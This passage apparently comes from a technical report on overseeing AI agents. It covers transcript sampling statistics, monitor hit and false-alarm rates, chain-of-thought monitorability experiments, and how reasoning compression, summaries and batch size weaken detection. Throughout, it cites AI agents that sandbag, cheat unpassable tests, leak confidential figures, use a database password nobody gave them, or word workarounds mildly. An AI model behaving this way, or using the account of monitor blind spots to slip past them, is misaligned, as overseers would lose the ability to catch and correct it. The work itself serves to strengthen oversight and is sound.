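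In either case, the gain has to exceed the evidence lost. For example, the full transcripts have a TV of 0.87, so a monitor that achieves a J of only 0.45 on them wastes 0.42. The truncated logs have a TV of 0.61, so the monitor does better with them only if it wastes less than 0.16. A monitor that wasted only 0.10 on the full transcripts would have a J of 0.77, above the limit of 0.61 for any monitor of the truncated logs.

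## Sampling transcripts when misbehaviour is rare

When reviewers read only a random sample of transcripts, they can miss misbehaviour because they didn't read the transcript or because they read it and didn't recognise the problem. The US audit regulator's sampling standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, makes the same distinction for financial audits. "Sampling risk" is the danger that a sample differs from the full set of items, and "nonsampling risk" covers other failures, such as overlooking an error in a document the auditor examined. Reading more transcripts reduces only the sampling risk.

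### The chance of catching at least one case

Suppose reviewers read a random share s of all transcripts, have a hit rate of H on the ones they read, and K transcripts contain misbehaviour. They catch a particular bad transcript only if it is in the sample and they recognise it, which has probability sH. If the misses are independent, they miss all K with probability (1 − sH)^K, so

P(at least one catch) ≈ 1 − (1 − sH)^K

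With s = 5% and H = 80%, sH is 4%.

| Bad transcripts (K) | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 75 | 95% | 3 |

The formula does not include the total number of transcripts, so reviewers who read 5% of them are as likely to find twenty bad transcripts among a million as among a thousand.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives this formula for a perfect reader and an exact version for a sample of fixed size. If K of N transcripts are bad and the sample contains m of the N, the chance of including a bad one is 1 − C(N − K, m)/C(N, m), where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. The two versions differ noticeably only when misbehaviour is common. If half of 100 transcripts are bad, reading exactly one at random has a 50% chance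 of finding a bad one, while giving each transcript a separate 1% chance of selection has a 39.5% chance.

Sampling works well against misbehaviour that recurs in many runs, because each run is another chance to notice it and one catch can prompt a search for the rest. At sH = 4%, the first instance that reviewers catch is on average the 25th. That may be acceptable if the agent is skipping a minor check, but not if it is copying customer data. A single severe act has a 96% chance of going undetected. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the total error they are willing to tolerate. The equivalent for AI agents might be to read the transcript of every run that had access to a live customer database.

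The formula overestimates the chance of discovery if reviewers' misses are not independent. Suppose an 80% hit rate means that reviewers always recognise 80% of the kinds of misbehaviour and never recognise the other 20%. The chance of discovering misbehaviour that recurs in 75 transcripts is then 78%, rather than 95%, and it cannot exceed 80% however often the misbehaviour recurs.

Factories use samples to decide whether to inspect a whole batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on acceptance sampling, describes plans in which an inspector examines n items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. For batches of 1,000 items, with n = 134 and c = 3, the inspector accepts about 97% of batches with 1% defective items and about 8% of batches with 5%. If the inspector accepted a batch only when the sample had no defects, the 97% would fall to about 24%. Under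 a scheme called rectification, the inspector examines every item in a rejected batch.

The same scheme would help a team that reads 50 of 1,000 transcripts and recognises 80% of the bad ones it reads. Suppose 20 are bad, and the team reads the other 950 whenever it confirms a case in the sample. On average, it would catch about 45% of the bad transcripts, compared with 4% if it stopped at the sample, and would read 580 transcripts. In a batch with no misbehaviour, it would read only 50. If only one transcript were bad, the chance of catching it would still be 4%, because no other bad transcript could trigger the full review.

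### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of transcripts is bad, a reader who never misses a bad transcript will find none in a random sample of n with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, and is lower still when p is higher. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. When n is above 30 and the sample contains no bad cases, 3/n is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

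An imperfect reader with hit rate H finds nothing in n transcripts with probability (1 − pH)^n, so the upper limit on prevalence rises to about 3/(nH). A team that reads 500 of 10,000 transcripts at an 80% hit rate and finds no misbehaviour can rule out a prevalence above 0.75%. Up to 75 of the transcripts could still be bad, which matches the number in the table at which the sample had a 95% chance of catching at least one. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would have to read about 3,750 transcripts.

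*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to plan a search for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. To rule out a flaw rate above 5%, a reader who catches every flaw must check about 59 transcripts and find none. A reader who catches 80% of flaws must check about 75, and one who catches 50% must check about 120. These figures assume that somebody checks every flag and removes the false alarms.

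One monitor's hit rate can vary widely between types of flaw, which affects what a clean sample can rule out. When Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for four types of flaw, its estimated hit rate ranged from 25% for ambiguous answer formats to 93% for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. A hundred clean transcripts would therefore rule out a rate above 3.2% for guessable tasks, but only a rate above 12% for ambiguous formats. Both hit rates are uncertain because people confirmed only about 20 cases of each flaw.

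A clean result can be badly misleading when the check misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a company's study of its own food-ordering agent, reports that an automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. If the gate caught every defect, zero flags would rule out a defect rate above 3%. But since it missed all 23, its hit rate was unlikely to be above 13%, and at 13% the same result would only rule out a defect rate above 23%. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge detected many problems, but the gate did not use its scores.

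An upper limit can be far above the best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. Suppose earlier reviews led the team to expect a rate of about 0.1%, with higher rates progressively less likely (an exponential prior). After 500 clean transcripts at an 80% hit rate, it would expect a rate of 0.07%, or 7 bad transcripts in 10,000. If it staffed its investigations for the limit of 75 instead, it might take reviewers away from work where they would catch more. The estimate of 7 relies on the earlier reviews being accurate, though, and a new model may behave differently.

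### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

A sample can give a good estimate of how common misbehaviour is while catching very few cases. If 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, someone who reads 200 at random and judges each correctly can estimate the rate to within about four percentage points, but will see only about 20 of the bad transcripts. Similarly, in an example from the PCAOB auditing standard, an auditor who examines every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatements projects $60,000 for the whole account, but the projection doesn't identify the errors in the unexamined items.

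When a monitor reads the transcripts, its flag rate is not the prevalence, because it misses some bad runs and flags some good ones. If the prevalence is p and the false-alarm rate is F, the expected flag rate is

f = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives

p = (f − F)/(H − F) = (f − F)/J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the two error rates from cases that people have labelled.

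*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had a hit rate of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, so the corrected prevalence is (5.3 − 3.1)/(94.1 − 3.1), or about 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

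This is a serious problem for monitors, because misbehaviour is usually rarer than false alarms. The earlier monitor, with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, flags 508 of 10,000 transcripts. The correction gives (5.08 − 5)/75, or the true prevalence of 0.1%. But if the team believed the false-alarm rate was 4.5%, it would estimate 0.8%, and if it believed 5.5%, an impossible −0.6%. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

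Checking the flags by hand gives a much more precise estimate. If reviewers confirm 8 of the 508 flags, and the monitor's hit rate is 0.8, the estimate is 8/0.8 = 10 bad transcripts. The standard error falls to about 0.035 percentage points, roughly an eighth of what it was, because false alarms no longer add to it. This assumes that the reviewers judge every flag correctly and that the team knows the monitor's hit rate.

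That hit rate is hard to measure. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and 100,000 at 0.1%. Planting synthetic cases avoids this search, but GovAI cautions that hit rates on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

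Error rates measured on one model's output may also be wrong for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by J, so mistakes in the error rates have a larger effect when J is small. The correction's variance also grows in proportion to 1/J². In one comparison, using one model's error rates for another led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A developer that measures its monitor's error rates on an old agent and uses them to correct results for a new one runs the same risk.

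### Choosing which transcripts to read

Suppose reviewers who make no mistakes can read 500 of the 10,000 transcripts. The monitor flags 508 transcripts, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. The other 2 are among the 9,492 unflagged transcripts.

| How reviewers choose 500 transcripts | Bad transcripts they expect to read | Share of the sample that is bad |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged, at random within each group | 4 | 0.8% |
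| The most suspicious | about 8 | 1.6% |

Ranking by suspicion catches about 16 times as many cases as random sampling, but a team that treats the ranked sample as representative will overstate the prevalence by the same factor. Dividing the 8 cases by all 10,000 transcripts understates the prevalence, because it counts every unread transcript as free of misbehaviour. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) compares the same two strategies for detecting fraud. Under random inspection, the share of fraud that inspectors catch rises only in proportion to the number of transactions they can inspect.

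Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups and draws a random sample from each. Reviewers can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each transcript by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. If they draw 250 of 508 flagged transcripts and 250 of 9,492 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript in the sample represents about 2 transcripts and each unflagged one about 38. If they find four bad transcripts, all flagged, they estimate 8 in total. Finding one more among the unflagged would raise the estimate to 46. The weighted estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy when few cases lie outside the flagged group. Mohl and colleagues used this design, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and still struggled to collect 100 confirmed cases.

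How quickly a ranking leads reviewers to a new problem depends on which sign of suspicion it uses. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) built *Hodoscope*, a tool that directs reviewers to actions that are unusually common in one group of runs, such as one model's. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the first confirmed case of cheating was on average the 4th action in the tool's order and the 91st in random order. Across three test sets, ranking reduced the number of actions reviewers had to read to find a first case by a factor of 6 to 23. These figures don't measure how many cases exist or how many the ranking would miss.

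A ranking can also hide a whole kind of misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues showed an AI judge an agent searching a project's history, where it could find the correct solution to its task. The judge called this routine until they gave it a report explaining the exploit. If such a judge ranked the transcripts, these runs would be near the bottom, and reviewers might never reach them. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), which deals with security checks, recommends giving every item that could be the dangerous one some chance of inspection. Suppose the team reserves 100 of its 500 readings for random transcripts. If the unrecognised exploit occurs in 200 of the 10,000 runs, those 100 readings have an 87% chance of including at least one of those runs.

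When the sample is evidence for outsiders, the party under audit must not be able to choose it. Karamuk and colleagues consider a data holder with 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and an auditor who inspects 10%. A single random sample misses every bad item about 35% of the time. If the holder can secretly draw five samples and show only the most favourable, the chance of hiding all 10 rises to 88%. They propose that the holder register cryptographic fingerprints of every item before a public source of random numbers selects the sample. The holder must also register a name for the audit, which prevents it from secretly starting again. This procedure doesn't show that the holder registered every item.

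### Reading a few in full or all in summary

A team with limited time can also read a summary of every run. In about eight hours, it could read 50 of 1,000 transcripts in full at ten minutes each, or summaries of all 1,000 at 30 seconds each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate is 75% for full transcripts with a d′ of 3, as before, and 20% for summaries with a d′ of 1.5.

| | 5% in full | Summaries of all |
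|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on what reviewers read | 75% | 20% |
| Share of all bad cases caught | 4% | 20% |
| False alarms | about 0.5 | about 10 |
| Chance of catching at least one of 20 bad cases | 53% | 99% |

Reviewers who read summaries catch about five times as many bad cases as those who read full transcripts, although each summary is much weaker evidence than a full transcript. They also raise 20 times as many false alarms. If 20 transcripts are bad, reviewers of the summaries flag about 4 bad and 10 acceptable ones, and reading those 14 in full takes another two hours and twenty minutes. With the same extra time, a team reading full transcripts could cover 64 instead of 50, but would still catch only about 5% of the bad cases.

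The advantage of summaries disappears if the team can tolerate only half a false alarm in total. The false-alarm rate for summaries must then be 0.05%, which lowers their hit rate to about 4%, the same share of bad cases as the team would catch by reading 5% of transcripts in full. The hit rate for summaries depends here on the extreme tail of the suspicion scores, where the assumption of normal curves is least reliable. Tolerating more false alarms helps much less when the team reads full transcripts. Even with 10 false alarms among its 50 transcripts, it would catch 4.9% of all bad cases, and it can never exceed 5%.

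At a 1% false-alarm rate, reading 5% of the transcripts in full would catch more misbehaviour than reading summaries only if the summaries' d′ fell from 1.5 to below about 0.55. No increase in the d′ of full transcripts could make the 5% sample catch more, because 95% of the transcripts would still go unread. The team would have to read 27% in full to match the summaries. If it holds the total number of false alarms at 0.5, however, the break-even d′ for summaries is about 1.5, so even a small drop in summary quality would make reading full transcripts the better option.

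These comparisons assume that summaries fail at random. If the summariser always leaves out one kind of breach, reviewers won't find it even if they read every summary. A 5% sample of full transcripts would have a 94% chance of exposing that breach if it occurred in 75 runs. Reading some full transcripts is therefore worthwhile even when summaries catch more cases overall, and it also lets reviewers measure what the summaries omit.

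The eight hours also exclude the time needed to write the summaries, which requires reading all 1,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, the reading alone would take people about 167 hours. In that time they could judge the full transcripts and catch 75% of the bad cases. Summarising everything therefore makes sense only if a model can do it cheaply. If transcripts average 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the model must read 50 million tokens. It could also give each transcript a suspicion score as it reads, so the team should check whether people reading its summaries detect more than the model does by itself.

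## Experiments that withhold parts of the record

An overseer can use both an agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, and its actions, which are its tool calls and answers. In the billing run, the reasoning at step 31 mentions the password for the live database, and the command at step 32 uses it. To find out how much the reasoning and the actions each add to detection, a developer can give a monitor the same runs several times and withhold a different part of the record each time.

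OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports an experiment from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* in which monitors received only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything the agent wrote. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, and built 13 evaluations across 24 test environments to measure it.

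### Three kinds of evaluation

Researchers can score a monitor only if they know the truth about each run. OpenAI's evaluations establish it in three ways.

| Kind of evaluation | How the researchers know the truth | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and compare the agent's answers with and without it | Whether the change influenced the answer |
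| Process | Experts list the few valid routes to a solution, such as the theorems that could solve a maths problem | Which steps the agent took |
| Outcome-property | A reliable check measures something about the output, such as whether code cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

Some of the evaluations involve misbehaviour, such as cheating, lying, bias or telling users what they want to hear. Others are neutral and cover ordinary work. OpenAI expects the neutral evaluations to matter more as models misbehave less often in tests, because a hit rate can only be measured when there is misbehaviour to detect. It leaves open how well the neutral evaluations predict failures to catch real misbehaviour.

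In intervention evaluations, nobody can observe whether a hint influenced a particular answer. Suppose an agent gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the hinted answers, but there is no way to tell which ones. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraction to score the monitors.

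They also correct a flaw in the original scoring, which kept a question if the behaviour was more common in 30 runs of the agent with the intervention than in 30 runs without it. An intervention that has no effect passes this test about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that didn't exist. The revised method uses 18 runs of each kind to check that the effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the other 12 of each kind to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour questions whose effects happened to be overestimated.

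The correction changed one result. Late in a training run, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, so many of the monitors' apparent misses were ordinary wrong answers. Before the correction, these had made the monitors seem to get worse at detecting sandbagging.

### How the score works

OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the hit rate by the correct-rejection rate:

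g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that guesses by flagging a random share f of runs scores f(1 − f). The score is 0 if the monitor flags every run or none, and highest, at 0.25, if it flags half.

The limits on detection from total variation distance carry over to this score. The hit rate and the correct-rejection rate add up to 1 + J, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So

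g-mean² ≤ (½ + ½J)² ≤ (½ + ½TV)²

A record with a TV of 0.5 therefore allows a score of at most 0.56. By the same inequality, if a monitor scores 0.81 in a simple test with known labels, the record must have a TV of at least 0.8, however well a better monitor might score.

Because the score is higher for balanced monitors, it can change when only the threshold has changed. The balanced and reluctant monitors described earlier have almost the same d′, but the first scores 0.71 and the second 0.49. A monitor can also score below 0.25 and still be better than guessing. A monitor with a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% scores only 0.10, yet it is ten times as likely to flag a misbehaving run as an acceptable one. When misbehaviour is rare, a review team might well prefer it to a monitor that scores 0.49 but flags half of all acceptable runs.

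### Reasoning, actions or both

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect sycophantic reasoning.

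How much a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning depends partly on what the evaluations test. In an intervention evaluation, a monitor that sees only actions has little evidence, because a final answer of "B" looks the same whether the agent calculated it or copied it from a hint. In the billing run, however, the request and the command at step 32 are enough to identify the breach without the reasoning. The gain would probably be smaller in a suite with more cases like the billing run.

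OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the comparison on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor still did much better with access to the reasoning than with actions alone, but how its results changed from one model to the next depended on which parts of the record it saw.

| What the monitor receives | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
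|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything the agent wrote | Lower at most output lengths |

Astra's reasoning was often shorter and left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and sometimes it was empty. In two tests, Astra was more likely than its predecessor to mention in its final answer what had influenced that answer, which helps anyone who sees only actions. Other gains were less welcome. For example, in one environment both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

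Monitors made some errors because the channel they saw left out relevant information. One evaluation tests whether an agent got the user's consent before acting. In some runs the user consented in a later message, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning could not know this. Dropping step 1 from the billing run causes the same problem.

In other cases the evidence was present but harder to recognise. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code restructuring. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lower score on short reasoning in this test to the monitor's threshold for suspicion, and a smaller part to Astra's milder wording. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed cases.

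Even the fullest of these records contains only what the agent wrote, so testing whether a monitor also needs the tool results requires separate experiments.

### Why longer reasoning is easier to monitor

In OpenAI's experiments, a setting called reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons. A higher setting makes the model reason more, so the monitor gets a different text and possibly a different answer to judge. The results therefore don't show how much detection would suffer if someone deleted half of a long chain of thought.

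These experiments suggest that developers can choose models that leave better records. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model needs more computation when it runs, and its capability may be slightly lower. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model size only once, and the medium-sized model was well off the trend. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, made little difference to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined.

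At medium effort, Astra reasoned much more briefly than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. In three environments, most of the gap closed when both models wrote equally long reasoning, but in two others it remained. One of these two adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it, and more text of that kind would not help a monitor.

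A model also has less need to write down its reasoning if it can solve the problem without doing so. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimated how difficult competition maths problems could be before models solved only half of them with no written reasoning. The estimated time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the trend is real, more of an agent's decisions could be missing from its written reasoning, even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

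### Separating the record from the monitor

OpenAI says monitorability depends on both the agent's record and the monitor that reads it. To isolate the monitor's effect, it had many models judge the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that reason before answering did better when they reasoned for longer. Since the agent's record did not change, the stronger monitors must have reduced the knowledge or utilisation part of Xu's shortfall.

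In a test on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, monitors' scores rose faster with increased monitoring effort when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. One plausible reason is that the chain of thought contained more evidence that a monitor would miss at low effort.

Guan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a chain of thought can be inadequate for monitoring. It may omit the relevant information, which they call a failure of faithfulness, or present it in a form the monitor can't interpret, which they call a failure of legibility. They don't require the reasoning to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. If an agent doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. Summaries can also safely leave out whatever the reader can fill in.

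A monitor may score low because the record lacks evidence of misbehaviour or because the monitor overlooked it, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. If a stronger monitor does better on the same text, the text must have contained evidence that the first one missed. If it does no better, the text may still contain evidence that both monitors missed. OpenAI's evaluations can therefore show that a record supports at least a certain level of detection, but they can't rule out that a better monitor would detect more.

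Giving a monitor more of the record doesn't always improve its performance. A 2026 study found that monitors did better with filtered records than with the full reasoning and actions in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test environment. Since filtering cannot add evidence, the monitors must have used the remaining evidence better, by enough to outweigh the loss of what was removed. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because withholding all of an agent's reasoning usually removes much more evidence than selecting passages from it does.

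### Asking the agent afterwards

An overseer may be able to get more reasoning from a model when the original is too thin to judge. OpenAI let agents finish their work, then asked a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with the request, reasoning and answer still in the model's context. The monitor read the reasoning the model wrote in response.

Follow-up questions improved monitorability on average across the suite and four models (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking), especially when the original reasoning effort was low. Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new reasoning improved it further. Monitors gained less when they saw only the model's answer to the follow-up question, without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in what they told the user but revealed more in their chains of thought.

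This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a follow-up question runs the agent again, and the agent is an additional source of information about its own behaviour. In the billing example, an overseer who had lost steps 31 and 32 could ask the agent whether it had used any password that nobody gave it, if those steps were still in its context. A team that had stored only a summary could not restore that context, so it would not have this option.

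The new reasoning may also be wrong. A model explaining an earlier decision could be reconstructing a likely reason, and it has another chance to mislead. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and tried only a few ways of asking. The method's main advantage is its low cost, since a team can reserve it for runs that a cheaper monitor flags as suspicious.

### Training that shortens the reasoning

Developers have a financial reason to shorten reasoning, because every token uses computing time. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how shortening the reasoning affects the record. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, rewarding correct answers. Whenever all the answers to a question were correct, they also penalised those longer than the median, penalising the longest most. A separate model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage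 (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility to an unaided person. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Measure | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning on GPQA science questions, in tokens | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Score on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
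| Score on MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |
| Score on AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Correct answers on AIME | 78% | 61% | 59% |

The reasoning lost about two thirds of its length, but the score on GPQA-Diamond fell by only 8%, apparently because most of the deleted text had little effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least ten percentage points. The share of chains of thought with at least one such passage fell from 41.9% to 37.4%, which is within the margin of error, although the average number of sentences fell from 71 to 24.

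An overseer may still need text that doesn't affect the agent's next action. For example, a remark that a password belongs to another team might not change what the agent does, but it would show that the agent knew this. The ratings also come from a judge who looked for complete and readable reasoning, so they don't measure how often misbehaviour is detected. The average rating could fall only slightly even if a few runs each lost one decisive sentence.

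To reverse the damage, Anwar and colleagues trained the compressed model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and the answers that followed. They rewarded a chain of thought if it made its answer more probable than the sampled chains did on average. Suppose the first of two sampled answers has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after the other reasoning. The average is 50%, so the reward before adjusting for the answer's length is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the answer had a probability of 90% after both, the reward would be log 1 = 0, because the reasoning would not help predict it.

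The training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalised the model for changing which outputs followed a given chain of thought, to discourage it from inventing a private code. On GPQA-Diamond, the training restored 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It restored less on tests further from the training questions (42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME).

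These recovery figures need replication. A recovery of 56.3% implies an average score of about 3.66, but in the paper's comparison of two versions of the method, the retrained model scores 3.465, slightly less than the compressed model scored before retraining. The judge may have rated the two sets separately, which could explain the difference. Retraining also improves only future records, and can't restore reasoning that the compressed model never wrote.

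Evidence that the method helps actual monitors comes from a different model with uncompressed reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the response would be unsafe. With the method, its balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% (J rose from 0.21 to 0.40). The share of unsafe responses also fell from 25.7% to 19.0%, so part of the improvement could come from a change in the model's behaviour.

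Reasoning can lose evidence without getting shorter. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about maths problems in the voices of various characters. They then gave it a second task alongside its main one and tested whether monitors could detect that task from its reasoning. Nobody told the model to hide anything, but the monitors' average g-mean² was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original model. The monitors were set for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the actual rate stayed near that, the hit rate fell from about 99% to 72%.

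The retrained model wrote shorter reasoning, but the gap persisted when Yong and colleagues compared chains of thought of similar length. The model often completed the second task without mentioning it. The loss on physics problems was 0.16 for second tasks the model could do without written reasoning and 0.07 for those that required it. A team that tracks only the number of reasoning tokens would miss this loss.

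### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Customers who use a model through its developer's interface may receive only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning from ordinary customers and offers summaries instead. Anthropic adopted summaries with its Claude 4 models in 2025, and Google did so with Gemini 2.5. Other models expose the full text, including the three that OpenAI used for its comparison with outside models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model.

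The developer and the customer can oversee the same agent using different records. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra covers full runs, including the chain of thought, while an outside evaluator may have only the actions and a summary. In practice, a monitor might do better or worse with the summary than with the raw reasoning.

No published experiment appears to have given the same monitor both the raw reasoning and the provider's summary of it for the same runs. The closest evidence is mixed. Models revealed less in their answers to follow-up questions than in the reasoning behind those answers, which suggests that text meant for users can omit what a monitor needs. However, filtered records often helped monitors. A provider's summary differs from both kinds of text, so neither result shows how much it reduces detection. A provider could settle the question by saving both the raw reasoning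 and the summary, then comparing monitors' hit rates on each at the same false-alarm rate. Outsiders could run a similar test on models with open reasoning, but they would have to supply their own summariser.

Summaries can also be missing altogether. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra, the user API (the connection through which customers' software calls the model) did not provide reasoning summaries consistently, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that this could undermine the monitoring it planned to do with the summaries. If each step independently has an 80% chance of losing its summary, evidence in the reasoning of only one step has a 20% chance of reaching the monitor, rising to 67% if the evidence appears in five steps. The chances would be lower if the gaps fell mainly on the steps containing the evidence. Because Astra sometimes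 writes no reasoning, a missing summary could mean either that the API failed to deliver one or that there was nothing to summarise.

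## Experiments that change how much a monitor reads at once

A monitor can judge an agent's actions one at a time, in batches, or only after the whole run. Larger batches cost less per action and let the monitor see how actions relate to each other, but they also give it more text to search and more chances to flag something harmless. An experiment comparing batch sizes must keep the misbehaviour the same and include acceptable runs at every size.

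### One action or eight

In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) varied how much a monitor reads at once, using monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before they take effect. They started from correct plans for tasks such as exchanging an item in an online shop, and in each plan they replaced one action that changes a record with a wrong one. Half of the wrong actions contained a wrong detail, such as a version of the item that the customer hadn't requested. Another 30% were changes that nobody had asked for, and 20% affected a different customer. They tested each wrong action on a copy of the database and kept only those that the database accepted.

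The monitor read the last one, two, three, five or eight actions, ending with the wrong one. In a separate call, it read the correct version, which differed only in the final action. The main monitor, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, judged 200 faulty plans and 31 correct ones in the retail domain. The d′ and c values below are calculated from how often it flagged the faulty plans and how often it flagged the correct ones.

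| Actions read | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 1.69 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 1.13 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 0.51 | −1.12 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.37 | −1.70 |

Llama's hit rate was highest at eight actions, but at that length it also rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans, so hit rates alone are a poor basis for choosing a length. Llama had become much more inclined to reject any plan, and worse at telling faulty plans from correct ones.

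Newer monitors did much better on single actions, but their performance dropped just as much when they had more actions to check. With one action to check, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of the faulty retail plans with 3.2% false alarms, a J of 0.953. With two actions, its false-alarm rate was 19.4%, and with eight it rejected every plan, including the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's J fell from 0.858 to 0 in the same way. The decline was milder in AppWorld, the second domain, where agents operate several simulated apps. Opus 4.8's J fell from 0.658 to 0.289 there, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.465 to 0.199. All six monitors did best with one or two actions in both domains.

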